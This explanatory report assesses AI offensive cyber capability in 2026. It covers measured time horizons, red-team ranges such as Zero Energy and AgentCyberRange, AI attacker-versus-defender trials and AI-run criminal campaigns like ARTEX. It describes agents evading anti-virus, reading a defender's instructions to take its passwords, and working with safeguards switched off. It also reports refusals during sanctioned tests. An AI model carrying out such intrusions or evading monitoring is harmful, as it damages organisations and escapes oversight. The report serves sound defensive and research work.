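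In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had put the doubling time at eight months. The newer rate would make the horizon almost six times as long in a year, compared with almost three times at the older rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. In May AISI could not say whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend.

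The estimates are weakest for long tasks, the ones that matter for the newest models. Only six tasks in the collection take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted its token limit. When a model almost never fails, the tests cannot show how long a task must be before it starts to fail, so the upper end of its horizon is mostly a guess.

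The human completion times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. If those tasks take six hours instead of ten, the newest models' time horizons are too high. The small number of models behind the trend seems to be less of a problem, because leaving out any one model released before Mythos Preview still gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months.

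The token budget affects the result more. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens when it calculates horizons, partly so that it can compare old models with new ones. Raising the limit to 50 million lifts the horizon of the best models from roughly two hours to 14, and makes the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. The 14-hour figure is imprecise because it is longer than any task in AISI's collection in May. Even so, the standard estimate understates what an attacker with a larger token budget could do.

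Other groups have found similar rates of progress. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten professional security experts and estimated that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculates that METR's results for software engineering imply a doubling about every 4.2 months. These studies used different tasks, so the evidence that horizons double within months is stronger than the evidence for any exact figure.

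Time horizons do not measure whether a model can take over a network, because the capture-the-flag tasks are self-contained and AISI leaves its two ranges out of the calculation. A model can be good at every separate skill and still fail to combine them, for example by forgetting a password it found 15 steps earlier.

### What a beginner can now do

RAND's June comparison of an AI agent with people using chatbots suggests that attackers need much less skill than in 2025. AISI commissioned the human half of the comparison, a randomised trial. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people, both novices and people with technical backgrounds, and gave half of them access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants worked on three attack chains, each covering an attack from beginning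 to end.

The trial found no statistically significant difference between the groups, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect because its 157 participants were divided both by skill and by access to AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

AI helped novices mainly at the beginning. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic knowledge and the motivation to continue, but did less to help them carry out the later steps. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

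The agent took less than an hour for each of the same tasks and cost less than $20 for all of them together. Sperisen and colleagues ran it on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, which anyone could buy access to, and a person stepped in only when a program had stopped responding. Participants in the human trial had to understand the chatbot's advice, type in commands and work out why any had failed, but the agent did all of this itself.

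During the tests, one model found and used another model's progress on a target, which saved it time and money but made the results slightly less reliable. Similarly, if the kitchen firm removed an intruder after a real break-in but left the intruder's changes on the server, a second attacker's agent might find them and get in faster.

The main change for unskilled attackers is that an agent can now write and run malicious programs for them on request. They used to depend on programs that more skilled people had prepared, even for publicly known flaws. Sperisen and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

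That is a narrower claim than saying a novice can take over a company. Opus 4.6, one of the models that solved RAND's tasks, never finished The Last Ones. A novice also has to find a victim, get a foothold and turn the access into money without being caught, and RAND's tasks covered little of that. But the kitchen firm's server is two years behind on updates, and breaking into such a machine is close to what RAND tested.

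Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run themselves. AISI reports on its website that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so at that lag, open-weight models of similar ability would have appeared between June and September.

### A separate measurement with lower scores

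In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested six models on a wider range of networks and found the models much less reliable. They set two kinds of task. In the first, the agent received only the address of a web application and had to find and exploit its flaws. The 15 applications were real and had 110 flaws, of which 56 were publicly known, 18 were unpublished, and 36 had been planted by the researchers.

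In the second kind, the agent received the address of an entry point to a company-like network. It had to break in and then take over as many machines as it could. The Last Ones doesn't test the break-in, because AISI's agents start inside the network. The eight networks contained 156 machines, but 113 of them were decoys that played no part in the intended attack.

Each model attempted every task three times. The table shows the average result and the result if one success in three attempts is enough.

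| Model | Web flaws, average | Web flaws, any of three | Network tasks, average | Network tasks, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 28% | 32% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 26% | 15% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12% | 21% | 13% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8% | 18% | 12% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 15% | 11% | 20% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

The network figures for Opus 4.7 leave out 12 attempts in which the model refused to continue for safety reasons.

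GPT-5.5's averages of 16.1% and 31.7% are not directly comparable with its success on The Last Ones. Liu and colleagues stopped each attempt after two hours at most, and allowed 500 actions on a network and 150 on a web application. They also made the agent find its own way in and surrounded the useful machines with decoys. AISI's results suggest that longer attempts would have raised the scores, though it is unclear by how much. AISI's "3 of 10" also counts takeovers of an entire network, whereas the 31.7% includes credit for partial progress.

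Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with hints. When they told the agents which web pages had flaws and of what type, GPT-5.5's score on the web tasks roughly doubled, to 33.0%. On the networks, naming the specific weaknesses raised its score to 46.3%. In the web tasks, much of the difficulty was finding the flaw. The best model found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away.

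For weakly defended organisations, the scores with hints may be more relevant. Criminals who scan the internet for a particular unpatched product already know which flaw they are looking for, so they can give the agent that information. They would have such a hint for the kitchen firm's server, but not for a well-kept system with an obscure flaw deep inside it.

The agents' failures inside the networks seem to come more from poor judgement than from a lack of technical skill. They spent a lot of effort on machines with nothing to exploit. In one network, agents took over an internal wiki but didn't properly search it for the passwords that would have got them further. An agent designed for security testing failed on the same cases. Results also varied between attempts. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 used a ready-made tool against a service and failed, but in another it wrote its own program and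 got in.

The agents occasionally did more than the test required. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI. At the time, installing every available update would not have protected users against that flaw.

### Defenders, alarms and the choice of target

Neither AISI's ranges nor RAND's targets had active defenders, and AISI did not penalise models for setting off alarms. Some of AgentCyberRange's networks, by contrast, had anti-virus software and honeypots, which are fake services that alert the owner when someone interacts with them. In selected networks, a simulated defender also reacted to suspicious behaviour such as repeated failed logins.

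The agents coped with some of these defences. When anti-virus software deleted a malicious file, they could alter the file and quickly regain access. But they set off honeypots repeatedly and left warnings in the logs. The overall scores combine results from networks with and without these defences, so they don't measure how much the defences helped. None of the scores includes a separate penalty for alarms, so an agent that reached its goal would get full credit however many alarms it set off.

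The lack of defenders also matters for the results on token budgets. An agent with more tokens can take more actions, which gives it more chances to succeed. If someone were monitoring the network, those extra actions would also increase the risk of getting caught, so the gains from larger budgets might be smaller. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

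People also chose the target in all of these tests, so the agents could decide only which machine in a network to attack next. The Last Ones has a planted route to full control. A real company's network might have no such route, and an agent could use up its budget there without success.

The route through a network might equally be much shorter. At the kitchen firm, a single password opens both the firewall and the server, and there is little else to reach. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps in The Last Ones before it got stuck, and a route through the kitchen firm's network probably has fewer than 16.

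## What changes when the network is better defended

The kitchen firm's systems are easy to break into, and nobody would notice if someone did. These are separate problems, and an organisation can fix either one without fixing the other. Hardening deals with the first by leaving an attacker fewer weaknesses to use, for example by taking the firewall's administration page off the internet and giving the server its own password. Active defenders deal with the second. They might see an alarm about a strange login at three in the morning and disconnect the server before the intruder gets any further.

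AISI's April finding was about networks that had neither hardening nor active defenders. By December, hardening alone was no longer enough to stop the best models, at least on the one hardened network for which AISI has published results. The evidence on active defenders is more limited, and much of it comes from an older model.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route, so an agent had to find an unintended one. Its designers also followed many of the usual recommendations for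 protecting a network.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. Both cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its fastest run, which made the headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and some coverage compared that with the five-hour run, but the time spent building it is little evidence of how human attackers would have done.

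GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Even so, this standard of hardening stopped a model released in July but not one that AISI tested in mid-November.

The two Astra models also worked in a way AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed ideas about where a weakness might be, ran experiments to check, and built or repaired their own tools. This is a problem for hardening because much of it consists of fixing known weaknesses, and an attacker who can find new ones can succeed even if the defender has fixed all the known ones.

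Twelve successes in twelve runs would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The larger uncertainty is that all the runs were on one network, Zero Energy. Another network, hardened just as carefully, might have no route that the model could find, and more runs on Zero Energy would not reveal that. AISI also cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

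### What survives the caveats

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The results therefore show what the models could do for someone who gets past the safeguards or obtains a version without them, rather than what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. In effect they started with a foothold, so the runs are evidence of what the models can do once inside, but not of whether they could have broken in from outside. The broad comparison with April still holds, because AISI had deliberately given the models a foothold in The Last Ones. The next version of the range will test starting from outside and from inside separately.

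Specialists spent five months on a network meant to be secure and still left part of it more open than they realised. The contractor who set up the kitchen firm's firewall had less time and nobody to review the work.

The lack of human defenders limits the conclusions most. As Thesis9 explains, Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to follow up alarms. Those controls did not stop the models, but a typical run lasted 15 hours with nobody there to react. It is unknown whether an agent could have stayed hidden from a competent team, or kept its access after the team found it.

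The range also differed from a real company's network in ways that could have made attacks easier or harder. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the agents had less to search but also fewer ways to attack, with no staff to trick. They also had no internet access, which probably made their work harder. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than the range required.

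### Hardened products and hardened networks

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its conclusion sounds like the opposite of AISI's. It found that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Much of its evidence comes from FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the top grade, Elite. The grades are predictions of difficulty and seem rough, because GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges and 30% of the Medium ones.

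The two findings are compatible if "hardened" covers a range of standards, as it probably does. The maker of a widely used product can spend years removing flaws from it. A company network combines many products with accounts and permissions that its owner has to set up, and one bad combination can be enough to let an intruder in. Zero Energy may have been well protected for a network and still easier to attack than the most secure individual products. OpenAI uses the same imprecise word to define its "Critical" cyber rating, which includes new kinds of attack on "hardened targets".

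Hardening can help even against an unknown flaw, as one of Irregular's cases shows. GPT-6 Astra found such a flaw in a common web browser and used it to run its own code inside the browser. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines such code. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over the browser completely.

In another case, the model found a flaw in what was then the latest version of a popular database system, so installing updates would not have helped. To exploit the flaw, though, an attacker had to be able to reach the database server over a network. A firm that keeps its database off the internet is exposed to far fewer people, although it remains exposed to an intruder already inside its network.

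### Attacking agents against defending agents

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) also put an AI defender into the network. Their attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished The Last Ones. It attacked each network first unopposed and then against a defender that could read logs, change passwords, block traffic and isolate machines. The defender had the administrator passwords and a full description of the network, while the attacker had to discover everything for itself.

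The defender was either Opus 4.6 again or alias2-mini, a smaller model from the researchers' own company, Alias Robotics, that customers can run on their own equipment. The table shows how far the attacker got. In the first two rows, the attacker had an hour to collect flags, and the defender controlled every machine. In the other two, the defender had a 30-minute head start, and the researchers counted the machines the attacker took over.

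| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Larger network, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Company range | 11 of 13 machines in 4h 11m | 6 of 13 in 12h 9m | 11 of 13 in 4h 45m |
| Military range | 16 machines in about 48h | 0 of 15 in 6h 53m | 0 of 15 in 4h 39m |

A single agent could manage the whole network cheaply, for about $1 to $6 per session. But the defenders earned the zeros in the first two rows mostly by hardening the machines quickly, so these results are weaker evidence for active defence than they appear. On the small network they finished within 15 minutes, while an unopposed attacker needed 29 minutes to collect its first flag. On the larger network they blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which at the kitchen firm would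 also stop staff from opening their own drawings. The score counts only captured flags, so it doesn't penalise a defender for this kind of disruption.

Defending only one machine achieved little. The attacker still took four of the six flags on the small network and 18 to 21 of the 30 on the larger one, because other machines had the same weaknesses.

The military range is the best example of detection followed by an effective response. The Opus defender used its head start to tighten the firewalls and remove malicious software left by an earlier simulated intrusion. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker kept trying for about six hours but never took over a machine.

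When alias2-mini defended the same range, the attacker also made no progress, but the defender did little to cause this. It had put its firewall rules on its own machine and was monitoring a part of the network that the attacker never reached. The range's built-in hardening held the attacker back, mainly through strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts.

Without a defender, the attacker took over the range, capturing 16 machines, when it had about 48 hours across several sessions. It captured none when the range was defended, but the comparison is not quite fair because those runs were much shorter. In its first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker captured only three machines.

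On the company range, both defenders lost. The Opus defender changed all the staff passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring software. The attacker logged in to that software, found one of the new staff passwords in its records, and used that password to take control of the network's accounts. The attacker took over fewer machines than the 11 in the table's unopposed run, but another unopposed session also ended with six after some machines crashed, so it is unclear whether the defender reduced the number.

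The alias2-mini defender noticed suspicious connections within about 20 minutes, whereas Opus had needed about two hours. But it changed no passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took as many machines as it had when unopposed. Early detection didn't help because the defender didn't close the route the attacker was using.

Defensive systems also gave the attacker more targets. In three of the four experiments on the company and military ranges, the attacker used the monitoring software for its own purposes. In one experiment, it read the defender's instructions on a machine the two agents shared, which contained passwords for everything the defender managed. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. A firm that gives a defending agent access to its whole network has to protect that agent at least as well as the network.

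Each defended setup on the two larger ranges ran only once, so small differences mean little. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also think their results overestimate how well defenders detect attacks, because the attacker was very noisy despite being told to be stealthy. The attacking model was also much weaker than the Astra models. A newer model would strengthen the defender too, and these experiments cannot show which side would gain more.

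### The same search, carried out by the owner

An organisation can also use a model to look for weaknesses before an attacker does. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a separate copy of the cloud platform that AISI's researchers use. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but held no real data. The teams assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

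Having a coding agent review the platform's source code was the easiest method to set up. It produced the most reports of serious problems, but many turned out to be less serious than the model had claimed or impossible to exploit. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, and this method used more staff time than any other.

The other two methods tested the running system. In one, an agent worked alone, and in the other, a security researcher approved each of its actions. Both found a flaw in how the platform separated users, which would have let an ordinary user access other people's work. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the whole route for less than £150 in tokens, and the entire project used less than £1,000.

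An intruder with a researcher's account could have paid for the same search. The owner's advantage is that it can search first, with access to the source code, and then fix the flaws it finds, as AISI did. This works only for organisations with someone who can judge the findings and make the repairs. The kitchen firm could afford the £150 of tokens, but its office manager could not tell a real flaw from a false report.

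AISI's usual detection systems were running during the search, so the exercise also tested them. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' permissions. An organisation that has bought an alerting product may therefore still be unable to detect an AI agent.

### Getting noticed and getting stopped

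Models seem to be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at attacking. Irregular used 22 short tasks to measure evasion, network attacks, and finding and exploiting flaws separately. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the evasion score rose from 51% to 52%, while the score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Only some of the 22 tasks cover evasion, so the sample is small, but the result fits the noisy behaviour of Opus 4.6 in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*.

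An attacker's noise helps the defender only if someone reacts to it. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes an exercise in which human specialists working for CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, attacked two organisations at the same time with the same methods. One organisation's staff caught the first malicious program and took affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded. The attackers read that organisation's security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

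They still took over both networks. Disconnecting a machine within minutes removes it from the attack, but an intruder who has another foothold, or can get one, continues from there. CISA's result suggests that a fast team of defenders might not have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, even though 15 hours would have given them plenty of time to act.

Hugging Face's defenders also failed to keep OpenAI's agents out, but they ended the intrusion. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face had identified and contained the attack by the time OpenAI contacted it.

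### What hardening still buys

Hardening still keeps some attackers out altogether. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the strongest models in July, never solved Zero Energy in AISI's tests, so attackers with only models of that class would probably struggle against a similar network. How long this lasts depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. If they stay four to seven months behind the leading models, one with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities would be available to download between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that it measured this lag before the biggest recent jumps in capability, so the next open-weight models may not follow the same schedule.

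Against attackers who do get in, hardening buys time. How much that time is worth depends on the chance that somebody notices. Suppose that in each hour of an attack there is a fixed probability p that a defender spots it, independently of the other hours. The probability of spotting it within t hours is then:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^t

If p is 5%, an attack lasting one hour has a 5% chance of discovery. One lasting 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, has a 55% chance, and one lasting 42.6 hours, the median for the older GPT-6 Astra, has an 89% chance. The 5% is only an illustration, because real alarms don't arrive this evenly and an attacker might hide better when someone is watching. But the formula shows why faster models are a problem for defenders even when they are no better at hiding.

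At the kitchen firm, p is close to zero because the firm keeps no logs, and nobody would read them if it did. Separate passwords and a closed administration page would still remove the easiest routes into its server, but if an intruder found another route, nobody would notice them during the extra hours.

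## AI-run attacks on real organisations in 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to run much of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group was well resourced. Its members chose targets for their value and made a few key decisions during each intrusion, but by Anthropic's estimate Claude did 80–90% of the work. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes slowed the group down with mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Less skilled attackers were also using AI, and in early 2026 one small operation attacked whichever organisations it could break into.

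### The firewall campaign of January and February 2026

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the criminals in the AWS case broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. The American company Fortinet makes these widely used firewalls. AWS found that the criminals got in through exposed administration pages protected only by weak or reused passwords, not through flaws in the firewalls' software. There were clusters of victims in regions including Latin America, West Africa and Southeast Asia.

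A firewall's settings are valuable to an intruder because they describe the network behind it. The files the criminals copied contained a map of each network, administrators' login details, and recoverable passwords for staff who logged in from outside. With those passwords, the criminals could connect to the internal network much as an employee would, then use the map to plan the next stage of the attack.

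The criminals used programs written with AI to decode and sort hundreds of these files. Another program surveyed each internal network and produced a ranked list of machines to attack. AWS recognised the AI-written code by its style. For instance, comments merely repeated the names of functions, and more effort had gone into the formatting than into what the program did. The programs were good enough to use but failed in unusual cases.

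The criminals used at least two commercial AI services. They used one to write most of their tools and plans, and another when they got stuck inside a particular network. The plans included expected success rates and time estimates, and cited academic research on AI attack agents. AWS thinks an operation of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

The criminals did far worse when they met any resistance. Inside the networks, they tried known flaws in other products, including backup software, and mostly failed. They noted that the victim had installed the update, had closed the route they needed, or was running a version without the flaw. They could not work out why an attack had failed or come up with a different one. In their final notes on one network they had entered, they described the most important machines as "well-protected" and saw no way to attack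 them. According to AWS, they usually moved on to easier targets in such cases.

### Why this is the clearest case of selection by weakness

The criminals left behind notes on their failures as well as their successes. These notes gave AWS better evidence of whether the criminals were looking for weak defences than a list of weakly defended victims, which cannot show this on its own.

The tools searched for exposed login pages of one make of firewall and tried commonly reused passwords on them. The criminals had therefore chosen a weakness before they had any particular victim in mind. According to TechCentral.ie, the victims' only apparent common feature was a FortiGate firewall that anyone could reach from the internet. The criminals also gave up on well-protected networks even after getting in. If they had wanted something specific from those networks, they would have had a reason to keep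 trying, as some of the agents did in the incidents at AISI and Anthropic.

AWS does not say how many firewalls the criminals tried without success, so nobody can calculate what share of the exposed ones they could open. It also doesn't say whether the criminals spent more time on richer victims once inside. Even so, of the cases described so far, this one offers the most direct evidence that weakness determined who became a victim.

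The criminals selected the targets, using scanning programs that AI had largely written and that applied a fixed rule. They ran the programs, chose when to ask for help with a network and decided when to give up. One of the AI services may have suggested targeting this make of firewall, though AWS does not discuss this. Even then, the criminals would have been taking advice, whereas the agents in the testing incidents chose their targets themselves and acted on that choice.

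Criminals were scanning for login pages and trying common passwords long before chatbots existed. AI probably made more difference to what this group could do after it broke into 600 firewalls. A small group without AI might have had to ignore most of its victims.

The kitchen firm's firewall fits the criminals' rule. The attack depended on an open administration page, a reused password and the lack of a second factor, so fixing any one of the three would probably have kept these criminals out.

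### What ARTEX does

In the firewall campaign, the criminals often had to apply the AI's advice on the victim's network themselves, and they got stuck at that step. An attack framework is software that removes much of this work by connecting a language model to hacking tools and running many stages of an intrusion automatically. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents split it into steps, run the tools, read the results and choose what to do next, against many targets at once.

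Most of the recent warnings concern ARTEX, a framework that a developer published on GitHub for authorised security testing. The main official account of its misuse is the FBI's alert of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so each operator connects it to one from an outside provider. It can use frontier models, but the FBI reports that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, partly because they were cheap. AISI's results for the best models are a poor guide to how these attacks worked, because many of the attackers got in using weaker models.

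Published accounts disagree about when ARTEX was released. The FBI dates the release to July 2026 and the first known misuse to August, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August. The FBI's date is probably more accurate, because the bureau dates the release and the misuse separately. The two release dates may be only days apart. According to the FBI, 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the project within ten weeks, and if that period ended when the developer removed the project on 8 October, it began on 30 July.

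The FBI issued a second warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), on 5 December. It covers attack frameworks in general and adds law enforcement to the list of targets. The warning uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because a Trump administration order requires the term (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI dates these wider campaigns to "at least October" and ARTEX to August. The dates don't conflict, because each marks the earliest activity the FBI is confident about in a particular set of cases.

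### Who the attackers went after

In South Korea, attackers seeking money used ARTEX against financial institutions and stole personal information on about 67,000 people. Greig reports that financial firms in Japan were also hit, and that the attacks became a national scandal in both countries.

The FBI's November alert also describes an attack on ConnectWise, an American company that makes software for managing other organisations' IT. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed the attack to a group aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft found that the group's AI agents took over accounts that ConnectWise's software used to log in to its customers' systems, and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants (individual organisations' separate areas of a cloud service).

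It is unclear how many of the 2,250 organisations the group entered. The FBI's alert refers to a compromise that "enabled access" to them, but in the text of the alert that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced on 19 November, the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins". The second wording agrees with Microsoft's account and is safer to use. The 2,250 are best counted as organisations the group tried to enter, and it probably broke into fewer.

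The best-known figure about ARTEX also seems to come from this attack. The FBI says some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, citing the same reference as for the 2,250 tenants. Microsoft had reported that speed for several of the ConnectWise attacks. The figure is therefore a fast time from one campaign, in which the attackers could exploit a supplier's trusted accounts. The typical time for an ARTEX attack isn't known.

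The European Commission's case is less certain. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission found the first signs of an attack on 22 October and confirmed it publicly on 19 November. A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool. The news outlet POLITICO reported that the EU's cyber security team had identified it as ARTEX.

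The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. It knew of no ransom demand and had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly, although it had notified some affected individuals. The investigation was still open in November.

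Figures for both targets and successes are available for only one of these campaigns. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign by another China-based group against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. According to The Hacker News, the attackers planted malicious software at nine of them. That is a success rate below 5%, though the attackers may have gained lesser access elsewhere. If an automated attack costs little per target, that rate could still be worthwhile.

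Some attackers used ARTEX to steal access to commercial AI models. Amazon investigated groups with links to China that were collecting customers' login keys for such models. Greig describes the operation as self-sustaining, because the attackers used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys. Such keys give attackers a reason to break into an organisation that holds no secrets and could not pay a ransom.

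### What the FBI says about who picks the targets

The FBI's most relevant statement, in its November alert, describes ARTEX as "requiring minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting", which implies that a person sets the objective. In December the FBI referred to "largely automated cyberattacks", which describes how attackers carry out their intrusions but doesn't specify who chose the victims.

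The Hacker News is clearer, writing that "humans still chose the targets and oversaw the runs" in the campaigns documented so far. This is the outlet's own summary and isn't presented as a quotation from the FBI. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which is based on that article, put "Humans Still Aim Them" in a headline that began with the bureau's name. The claim is probably right, but the FBI's own wording supports only a weaker version.

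An objective can be narrow, such as "get into this bank", or broad, such as "get into this software company's customers", which leaves the attacking software to identify the victims. With a broad objective, nobody would have needed to type in 2,250 names for the ConnectWise attack. In either case a person has decided what kind of organisation to attack, much as the criminals in the firewall campaign did.

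The harder case is an organisation that the attack only passes through. The FBI warns that agents can map which organisations trust one another, and that attackers can use ARTEX to get from a weak supplier into a larger company's network. Suppose the kitchen firm fits kitchens for a national housebuilder and has a login for the housebuilder's ordering system. An operator names only the housebuilder as the objective. The agent finds the kitchen firm and chooses to attack it first, partly because its firewall is easy to open.

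The FBI says the technology makes this possible. It is hard to know whether an agent has already picked a small supplier this way, because victims can seldom see what the operator asked for. Attackers' own ARTEX installations may be the best place to look, because they may hold the operators' instructions. Researchers have already examined some of them to find out which AI models they use.

There is some evidence that AI-run attacks pick out weakly defended machines once inside a network. The FBI's November alert describes agents that checked which of a victim's machines lacked a certain security product. An intruder who knows this can stay on the machines where they are least likely to be detected. The alert doesn't say whether an operator asked for the check or the agents ran it without being told to.

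### How many copies of ARTEX are in use

Operators control ARTEX through a web console that they host themselves. Many leave their consoles visible to the whole internet, so researchers can count them. Censys, a company that maps machines on the internet, reported 1,465 (Lake, *ARTEX*, 2026). Intezer, another security company, found more than five times as many, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

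| Consoles | Period | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,465 | Early November | Exposed at the time of the count | Lake |
| Over 1,600 | Early November | Exposed at the time of the count | FBI |
| About 4,200 | Week ending 24 November | Online during that week | The Hacker News |
| 8,427 | 1 June to 24 November | Every console seen in the period | The Hacker News |

Most of the gap exists because the first two figures include only consoles online at one time, while the last includes every console that appeared over almost six months. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less. About 160 new ones appeared each day after 8 October, so if each had lasted eight days, around 1,300 would have been online at any moment, close to Lake's figure. The real number would be somewhat higher, because 1,458 of the consoles lasted a month or more.

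The two early November figures probably come from the same source. Greig reports that the FBI took its number from Censys's research, so "over 1,600" may be a slightly later count of a rising total.

None of these figures is a count of attackers. Security researchers and companies' own testers also run ARTEX, and Intezer counted a console twice if it moved to a new address. The FBI, however, expects many more installations to be hidden behind firewalls or on private networks. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the roughly 1,400 consoles known in early November, or about 140, were running alongside other malicious tools. This is one clue to the share that is malicious, but some of those consoles could belong to professional testers, who use many of the same programs as criminals.

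The trend is more reliable than the totals. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the developer took the project down. Only 831 of the 8,427 consoles date from before the removal. An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day of the removal, and by 24 November users had copied it more than 6,900 times. Publicity around the removal may have helped ARTEX spread, but the attacks were also in the news at the time, so the effect of the removal itself is unclear.

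### Whether attacks have become more common

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It published its findings in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which Martin (2026) summarises in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving attack frameworks, most often ARTEX. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, some of the attacks caused downtime. Others gave the attackers a foothold that a person or an agent could use later.

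The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the hacking tools their agents ran offered nothing an ordinary attacker did not already have. But the agents were faster and more thorough, learned from failures immediately and were cheap to run. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes. The agency thinks good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

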